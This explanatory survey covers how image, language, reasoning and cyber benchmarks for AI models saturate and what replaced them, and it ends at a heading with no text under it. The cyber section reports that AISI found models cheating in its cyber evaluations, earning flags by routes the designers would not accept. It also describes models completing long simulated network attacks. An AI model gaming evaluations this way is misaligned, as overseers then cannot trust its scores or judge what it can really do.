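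Some of the missing half point came from models learning the habits of the original labellers. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A system that recognised everything and picked a correct label at random would match the original label about 30% of the time in this category, but two of the leading models matched it 71% of the time.

This result can be reconciled with Recht and colleagues' finding that gains carried over in full to new pictures, if the labelling habits carried over too. When workers label new pictures in the old way, a model that has learned their habits scores higher, but it loses that advantage when the labels come from a different procedure. A new sample can therefore have the same faults as the benchmark it replaces.

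Relabelling raised the best single model's score from 88.4% to 90.6%, because answers marked wrong under the old labels counted as correct under the new ones. This narrowed the gap to 100%, but it also raised the effective ceiling, so more of the remaining errors were real.

### How many labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged suspicious cases. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged case, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it, which happened for 51% of the flagged cases on average.

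The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw, a large collection of sketches. ImageNet's rate was 5.8%. These are lower bounds because the workers checked only the flagged cases. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16%, which suggests that ImageNet's total is closer to 20%. In more than half of those problem pictures, a second label was equally valid.

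Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the wrongly labelled images alone. On those images, NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the labellers' systematic mistakes. The reversal may be exaggerated, because the algorithm took its corrections from the predictions of another ResNet, which could have favoured similar models.

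ImageNet top-1 accuracy is still the most widely reported figure in visual recognition, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators to relabel the validation images from scratch, with suggestions from AI models. They judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet category, and 3.8% show no object from any of them.

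The best model tested, EVA-02, scores 91.3% on the original labels and 91.4% on the new ones. On images with a single label that both sets agree on, it scores 96.9%, but where the new single label contradicts the old one, it scores 35.6%. Specialised classifiers therefore have little left to gain on ImageNet's undisputed images, and much of their apparent room for improvement is on the disputed ones. General-purpose models have further to go: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 77.6% on the new labels.

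### Successors that changed the test

Other researchers tried to make the images harder. ObjectNet (2019) contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. For ImageNet-A (2021), researchers searched for natural photographs that a standard ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. This method guarantees room for improvement at the start, but it also picks up images with wrong labels.

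Volkov and colleagues tried to estimate how many labels in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are wrong. They took images on which two very different models gave the same answer and checked how often that answer contradicted the label. In ImageNet-A it did so for 14.8% of these images, compared with 2.6% for ImageNet pictures from the same categories with corrected labels. For ObjectNet, the corresponding figures were 9.0% and 5.3%. They conclude that at least 433 of the 7,500 labels in ImageNet-A are wrong. This assumes that the two models give the same wrong answer equally often on ImageNet-A and ImageNet, which is doubtful because ImageNet-A's images were chosen because they mislead models.

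ImageNet-C (2019) adds visual noise, blur or artificial snow to the original ImageNet validation images. It measures how well a system classifies degraded images, and its makers can make it harder by degrading them further. It reuses the original labels, including their errors.

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, or VTAB (2019), replaced ImageNet's single task with 19, including classifying satellite images, classifying medical scans and counting objects. A system gets 1,000 labelled examples for each task, so its average score reflects how quickly it adapts to unfamiliar tasks. MMMU (2023) moved further from ImageNet, with about 11,500 questions drawn from university-level exams and textbooks and accompanied by images such as diagrams, charts, chemical structures or sheet music. A system can get a question wrong by misreading the diagram or by not knowing the chemistry, so the score does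 not measure vision alone.

The right replacement for a saturated benchmark depends on what its owner wants to find out. If models may have adapted to the old tasks or seen the answers, fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty are the right choice, because nothing else changes. They will not separate systems that have really mastered the skill. Harder or different tasks can, but a lower score on them is not evidence that the old score was inflated, since the test now measures something else. Recht and colleagues could distinguish between these two explanations for a lower score because they ran old and new models on both test sets.

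## How language and reasoning benchmarks reached their ceiling and what replaced them

Language benchmarks saturated faster than image benchmarks. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Dynabench* that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, six on ImageNet and only one on GLUE, a language benchmark from 2018. Researchers have since tried harder questions, questions chosen because current models get them wrong, much broader collections of tasks and, in 2026, an interactive environment.

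### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, combines nine tests of English. A system has to decide, for example, whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. The system's score is its average over the tests, so a system built for only one of them does badly.

OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on the GLUE benchmark in June 2018, and Google's BERT scored 80.5 that October. Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance at 87.1 in *Human vs. Muppet*, using crowd workers with only brief training on each task. By early July 2019, about 15 months after GLUE appeared, the best model scored 88.4.

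Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had already prepared a successor, *SuperGLUE*. It kept the single average score but had eight harder tasks, including two from GLUE on which models still lagged. The team asked other researchers for proposals and chose tasks that people could do but BERT could not do well. A system based on BERT scored 71.5, about 18 points below the human score of 89.8. Google's T5 closed almost all of that gap within six months, scoring 88.9 in October 2019, and Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score in January 2021 with 90.3. The size of the initial gap was of little use for predicting how the next models would score.

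Beating the human score did not mean that models understood English as well as people. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that people had often answered only a small sample of the questions that the models answered. Models could also use shortcuts on some of the tests. In MultiNLI, one of GLUE's nine tests, a system has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence. It got about 53% right, well above the one third expected from guessing, because the crowd workers who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording. For instance, they often used a negation when they needed a contradiction.

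### Questions written to fool the current model

One response to both problems was to have people write questions while a model tried to answer them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the same three-way judgement about pairs of sentences. A crowd worker saw a short text and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit that answer. If the model predicted the wrong answer, other workers checked that the sentence fit the target answer, and the team kept the verified questions for the test set. If the model predicted the right answer, the writer tried again.

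The team did this three times, using BERT in the first round and groups of stronger models in the second and third. The resulting benchmark stayed difficult for a while. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 40% on the third round, where guessing gives 33%.

New questions took more work to produce as the models improved, which is also when a benchmark's owner most needs them. A writer needed an average of 3.4 tries to fool BERT and 6.4 to fool the second-round models, and the time per successful question rose from a little over three minutes to almost six. Other people also had to check each successful question.

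Dynabench applied the method on a permanent website with four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. The hope was that a benchmark that changed as models improved would never saturate. But scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, because the questions differ in difficulty and the later ones target different models.

The questions are also biased against the model used to select them. Suppose two models each fail 20% of all the questions people might write, and each fails half of the questions the other fails. If the test keeps only questions that the first model fails, the first model scores 0% and the second 50%, although they are equally able. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this kind of effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Selection lowered every model's score, but lowered the score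 of the model used for selection the most.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that such a test can leave out whole skills that the current model has already learned. A later model could then lose one of these skills without scoring lower. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found a related problem with using adversarial questions as training data. Models trained on them did better on other adversarial questions but worse on many ordinary questions from new sources.

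Selecting the questions that a model fails also collects mistakes, as it did in ImageNet-A. Suppose that 3% of the candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and that a good model fails all of these and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 candidates, it fails 3 faulty questions and 9.7 sound ones, so 24% of the selected questions are faulty. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound questions, the faulty share rises to 61%. The checks in *Adversarial NLI* were therefore essential, and such checks matter more as models improve.

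In both projects, people reacted to a model while they built the test. The questions do not change once finished, so any later model is tested on a fixed set of tasks, and no opponent reacts to it.

### Replacement by breadth

Other researchers tried to build benchmarks that covered so many skills that no model could master them all soon. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest of these, BIG-bench. About 450 authors contributed 204 tasks, including choosing chess moves, solving logic puzzles and guessing a film from a string of emoji.

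BIG-bench's size did not keep it in use. Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) picked out the 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater, and called them *BIG-Bench Hard*. When they prompted OpenAI's Codex to write out its reasoning before answering, it beat the average rater on 17 of the 23. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one testing a similar skill, because the best models had nearly perfect scores on many of the originals. Akhtar and colleagues nonetheless count BIG-Bench Hard among the benchmarks that still separate the top models. These findings can both be true if the leaderboard included weaker models. They could not compute their saturation index for the full BIG-bench because they found no sufficiently up-to-date leaderboard.

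A broader benchmark takes more work to run, since each new model has to go through all the tasks. It also makes gains on the unsolved tasks harder to see in the average score. If models already solve 150 of 204 equally weighted tasks, a ten-point gain on the other 54 raises the average by only 2.6 points.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) built *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) in response to developers reporting inconsistent, self-selected results, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. Before HELM, developers had tested their models on an average of only 18% of its core scenarios. The HELM team tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised this average to 96%. Besides accuracy, they measured other properties, such as how well a model's confidence matched its results and how often its text was toxic.

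This made the comparison fairer without making any test harder. HELM's accuracy scores saturate when its tests do, so its 2025 edition for general capabilities uses newer tests, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

### Harder exam questions

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8% in their own fields. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December. Google sampled 32 answers per question, so its score is not strictly comparable with GPT-4's.

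By then, errors in MMLU itself probably accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.5% of the benchmark had a mistake, such as a wrong key, an unclear question or several correct options. They found problems with 57% of the virology questions they examined. A perfect system would therefore score around 94%, perhaps slightly more with lucky guesses.

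MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has about 12,000 questions. Its makers removed easy and faulty ones from MMLU, added harder problems and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. The extra options reduce the effect of guessing. If a system knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random among *m* options, its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

With four options, systems that know 80% and 90% of the answers and guess the rest score 85% and 92.5%. With ten options they score 82% and 91%, so the gap between them grows from 7.5 points to 9. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, far more than the change in guessing can explain, so the questions were also harder.

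*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) has only 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but they are much harder. People who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question. GPT-4 scored about 39%. Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. In September 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored about 77% on this subset, compared with 70% for experts OpenAI had recruited.

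*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Like *Adversarial NLI*, it selected questions that models got wrong. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 attempts to leading models, and only the roughly 13,000 questions that those models failed went on to human review. On the resulting benchmark, GPT-4o scored about 3% and o1 between 8% and 9%.

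The *Comparative Assessment* collects the best figures that developers of four frontier models had published by August 2026.

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Best score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 73% (GPT-4o) | 91.6% (Claude Opus 5) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4, full GPQA) | 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 3% (GPT-4o) | 64.7% (Claude Opus 5, with tools) |

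GPQA Diamond can hardly rank the best models any more. It has 198 questions, so a score of 94.1% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Even if every question were sound, another model would need about 98% for its lead to be statistically significant. The test still separates weaker models. Inkling, a smaller model, scores 87.2%, and India's Sarvam-105B scores 78.7%.

Models seem to have 35 points left to gain on Humanity's Last Exam, but some of these are unreachable. FutureHouse, a research organisation, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers put the figure at about 18% in their own review of similar subjects. Part of the rise in scores since 2025 comes from letting models search the web or run code instead of answering from memory.

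### FrontierMath and its correction

*FrontierMath* (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, usually a number or a formula, that a program can check. When the set launched in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to many of the problems, although Epoch held some back as a check.

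In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level math problems, to FrontierMath. The best model solved two or three of them, about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch replaced the whole benchmark with a corrected version, described on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, and Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* both report this figure, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98%. According to QbitAI, the model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch.

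The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the rise of more than 90 points is not an exact measure of progress, but the corrections cannot explain much of it. The 42% error rate covers all tiers. If it also held for the original Tier 4, and every error made a problem impossible to solve, the 5% score at launch would be about 9% on the sound problems, still far below 97.6%.

The errors cast more doubt on scores from the years before the correction. Mathematicians had written and reviewed these problems, which costs far more than crowd-sourced labelling, and a large share still needed repair. Many of the faults would have been hard to spot while models failed nearly everything. Strong models help expose such faults because several may agree on an answer that contradicts the key. A very hard benchmark may therefore have little useful life left by the time its answer key is trustworthy.

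Published scores can also change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI first listed a FrontierMath score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in its launch post, then changed it to 78% and later to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune*, which had compared saved versions of the post, that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run.

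### ARC-AGI, from static puzzles to unfamiliar games

Unlike the exams, the ARC-AGI series is designed to make knowledge irrelevant. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each task shows pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. A test-taker usually sees two to five pairs, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The rules use only ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

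The first version of ARC-AGI remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models alone brought little improvement. The 2024 winner reached 53.5% by continuing to train its model on each test task's examples. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with limited compute and 87.5% with much more.

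ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to apply several rules at once. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 in the first version. The foundation had more than 400 untrained people try the tasks to confirm that all were solvable. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which restricts computing power, solved 24% at a cost of 20 cents per task, according to ARC Prize. When the third version came out in March 2026, the technology news site The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated. On the ARC Prize results list, which runs to 20 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. On 4 December, the foundation announced that four teams with small competition entries had also passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner scored 91.25% using an open-source model without internet access, according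 to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

The foundation thinks that training on similar puzzles explains part of this success. Models could not have memorised the private tasks, but a developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of invented puzzles would cover most kinds of rule that the private test could use. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in which the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own code for colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the instructions mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much of the score came from that knowledge.

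ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the first major change of format since 2019, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The system gets no instructions and does not know the goal. At each turn it sees the grid and chooses one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. It has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions, then plan how to reach the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

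The foundation set up its own game studio to make the environments and tested them for difficulty and similarity. People had to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and a program that pressed random buttons for a million steps was not allowed to win any level after the first. The team also compared programs that solve the games. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

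The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions that a system takes with a human baseline. Only moves in the game count, so a system can reason for as long as it likes between them. Under the rules at launch, a completed level earned

(human actions / system's actions)²

with full credit for a system that matched the baseline. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 gets 25% and one that takes 200 gets 1%. A system that finished every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline would thus have a total score of 1%, and one that needed only 26% more actions would have 63%. A very low score can mean that a system is stuck or that it is wasteful, and a modest gain in efficiency can look like a leap.

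The grid in ARC-AGI-3, like a static cyber range, changes only in response to the player's moves. Even objects that may seem to pursue goals follow the game's fixed rules, and no opponent adapts its strategy to beat the player. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good test of what interaction adds to a benchmark without a reacting opponent.

### Six months from 0.5% to the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best frontier score at launch, 0.50% after the foundation rescored the results in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. About two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 30.2% and completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

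OpenAI objected to the test conditions. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older parts of the conversation to save space. ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for everyone, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair.

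When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

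Results at different reasoning settings show how much the harness matters.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning raises the score by 24 points. In the Provider Adapter, all four scores lie within 1.5 points of each other, and TNW notes that the model scored 96.7% there even with reasoning switched off. Whether the same games can distinguish between the four settings of one model therefore depends on what the software lets the model remember.

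The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. For games that the model solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% less text and were about 3.7 times as fast. A model that has to reconstruct its understanding from notes presumably spends much of its effort doing so.

Many reports compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. As TNW points out, the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large rise in two months. The Standard score is better for ranking models from different companies, because all of them get the same software. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer can achieve, since OpenAI offers the functions it uses to any developer. It is also the relevant score for someone who needs to know the most a model can do, and it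 was already at the ceiling.

Later models have scored higher in both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), published in December on the small news site Paktechstan, gives the newest pairs of scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The highest Standard score in Faisal's article is 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's results list confirms the 100% and 97.5% scores but does not include the harness used for each. Faisal's article is the only source for the November models' Standard scores, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the leading models still differ by more than ten points on the Standard harness, while all three models in the table score within 2.5 points of the maximum with the Provider Adapter.

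The Standard harness has this headroom partly because models must rely on notes they write to themselves. A model may score lower there because it is worse at exploring and planning, or because it is worse at writing those notes. Gemini 4 Argon scores almost 48 points lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 30 points lower. The ranking of models in the Standard harness therefore reflects how well they manage memory as well as how well they learn new games.

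Some evidence also suggests that models have become better at this kind of game in particular. The Decoder reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It recognised the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although he cannot tell from his test what Anthropic trained on. Two puzzles are too few to settle the matter, and Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, responds that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

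Training on similar games probably does not fully explain Astra's performance, because it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, in games it had presumably never seen. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The foundation calls this a step change in capability but does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

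That way of playing works because the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, as the foundation points out, so a player who has found the rules can rely on them until the end of the game. Interaction forced models to explore, which the static grids had not, and it brought scores down from over 90% to below 1%. Within six months, a model had learned to explore well enough to remove nearly all of the headroom this created, in its best harness. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one. The shrinking lifetimes reflect the general speed of AI progress and don't prove that interactive tests saturate faster than static ones, but they give no sign that interaction makes a benchmark last longer.

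According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

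## How cyber benchmarks reached their ceiling

In 2024, the best AI model solved fewer than one in five of the security puzzles in Cybench. By December 2026, two models had taken over part of a simulated company network that specialists had spent five months securing. Between those dates, test designers moved from single puzzles to flaws in real programs and then to whole networks. Most of these changes restored room for higher scores for a while, but the last one did not do so for the newest models.

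### Security puzzles

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench's 40 tasks in 2024. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven tasks (17.5%) without hints. The models solved only tasks that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% with a single attempt per task. With 40 tasks, that score has a standard error of about four points. Cybench can no longer rank the best models, because even another model with a perfect score would lead by only seven points, or 1.7 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

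Such puzzles were still difficult for AI systems in April 2025, when Hack The Box, a company that runs capture-the-flag contests, entered AI teams against 403 human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the human teams did, but fell far behind on the last challenges, which needed several steps. Hack The Box supplied these figures while launching a product for testing AI systems. Later in 2025, GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world.

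Two studies published by RAND, an American research organisation, show a similarly quick change. In the first, novices and more technical users had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025, but the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In the June 2026 re-test by Sperisen and colleagues, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

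The comparison doesn't isolate the models' progress, because the setup changed too. In 2025 a person had to read the chatbot's advice, type the commands and make sense of the errors, while Claude Code did all of this itself. Some runs were also not independent. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress that another had left on the target, which saved time and money. They treat this as a finding about real attacks, but it also means that testers need to reset every machine between runs if they want to compare times and costs. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main result, since the challenges had clearly become easy for anyone able to install Claude Code.

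### Flaws in real programs

CyberGym came out in June 2025 with 1,507 tasks, nearly forty times as many as Cybench. Each task is based on a flaw that Google's automated testing service had found in a real program written in C or C++. Its four levels differ in how much help the system gets. Most developers report Level 1, where the system receives a description of the flaw and the program's unpatched source code. It must locate the flaw and produce an input that triggers it.

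CyberGym's early scores were about as low as Cybench's. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, gives 17.9% for the best single model at launch, Claude Sonnet 4, and about 20% for the best combinations of model and harness. Ten months later, in April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. Several companies have since claimed scores above 90%.

depthfirst considers Level 1 saturated although no one has reached 100%. Its engineers looked at failed tasks and found that some of the failures had little to do with the system's skill. Sometimes the harness imposed a limit that got in the way, or the system triggered a different flaw from the one in the answer key. In other cases the description, the repair and the answer key did not agree with each other. The company has its own internal benchmark and may have an interest in declaring the public one finished, but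 its account fits Epoch AI's separate finding that about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague.

The benchmark's 1,507 tasks keep sampling error small. At a score of 92%, the standard error is 0.7 points, so a lead of about two points is statistically significant. But two points are only 30 tasks, and 5% of the benchmark is 75. A company could gain a significant lead entirely on faulty tasks, for instance by adapting its harness to how the scoring program grades answers. ImageNet had reached the same state by the end of its competition.

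Giving the system less help with the same flaws would be an easy way to recover some of CyberGym's headroom. Level 0 already does this, though few developers publish results for it. The research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that built CyberGym has also released CyberGym-E2E, which has 920 tasks from 139 projects. Each task requires the system to discover a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it.

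OpenAI replaced a benchmark for a different reason, a concern about contamination. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, an article on noze.it, reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version.

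With 20 tasks and a score of 39%, the standard error is about 11 points, so chance can't explain a drop of 61 points. Contamination can explain it, but so can harder tasks, and Astra's two scores alone aren't enough to tell which is responsible. The new version did separate the models, since Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, so a task built around one known flaw no longer restricts the strongest models to the route its designer intended.

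### AISI's narrow tasks

AISI grades its suite of "narrow cyber tasks" by the experience a person would need to do them. According to a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. That year, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that requires up to ten years of experience.

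A few months later, such successes were routine. The small news site gentic.news reports that, on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. The tasks could therefore still measure some further improvement. The gap of less than three points between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may also reflect a real difference in capability, because the comparison appears to have used the earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

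AISI's estimate of the models' time horizon ran out before the scores reached their ceiling. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time that a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a chosen success rate, such as 50%. To find it, testers fit a curve to the results. A common choice is an item response model that uses the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

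Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take a person ten hours. Once a model solves more than half of them, its horizon is longer than any task in the suite, and testers have to extrapolate. Their estimate of the horizon then depends on *β*, which they can estimate only from how the model's failures are spread across short and long tasks.

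| Success on ten-hour tasks | Horizon if *β* = 2 | Horizon if *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 70% | 15 hours | 23 hours |
| 95% | 44 hours | 190 hours |

At a 95% success rate, there are few failures to estimate *β* from, and the two plausible answers differ by a factor of four. By May 2026, progress was speeding up, and AISI could tell that the newest models were above its earlier trends, but it could no longer use the suite to estimate their time horizon reliably.

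It remained useful for less capable models. In July 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI also found that raising the compute limit changed both the models' measured capability and how fast the frontier seemed to advance, so part of a trend can come from the limit the tester chose. It found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations as well. A model that gets the flag in a way the designers would not accept still earns the point unless someone reads the record of the run.

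### Networks with a planted route

AISI also built two cyber ranges to test whether models could carry out long attacks. "The Last Ones" simulates a small, weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to attack. SpecterOps, an American security firm, says in *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) that it helped to build this range. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. The designers planted a route to the goal in both ranges.

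Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. That month, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in later AISI tests. That version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news, and in 3 of 10 according to the later account.

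Ten attempts each are too few to rank models this close together. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able, nine completions in twenty runs would split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. More runs would help, but long attacks take a lot of computing.

The number of completions also changes very quickly once models become reliable. If a model completes each step with the same probability *q*, and a single failure ends the run, it completes all 32 steps with probability *q*³².

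| Success per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

In real runs, a model can usually retry a step, and some steps are much harder than others. But the table shows why a long range can seem out of reach for years and then be completed within months. A model that succeeds nine times in ten at each step almost never reaches the end, but at higher reliability, a modest further gain doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%. The average number of steps completed, which AISI also records, changes more gradually and so tracks progress better.

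The Last Ones was not saturated at 6 completions out of 10, but Sperisen and colleagues already saw AISI's results for Mythos Preview as a sign that ranges of passive, vulnerable systems might soon be saturated. Without waiting for that to happen, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security.

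### Zero Energy

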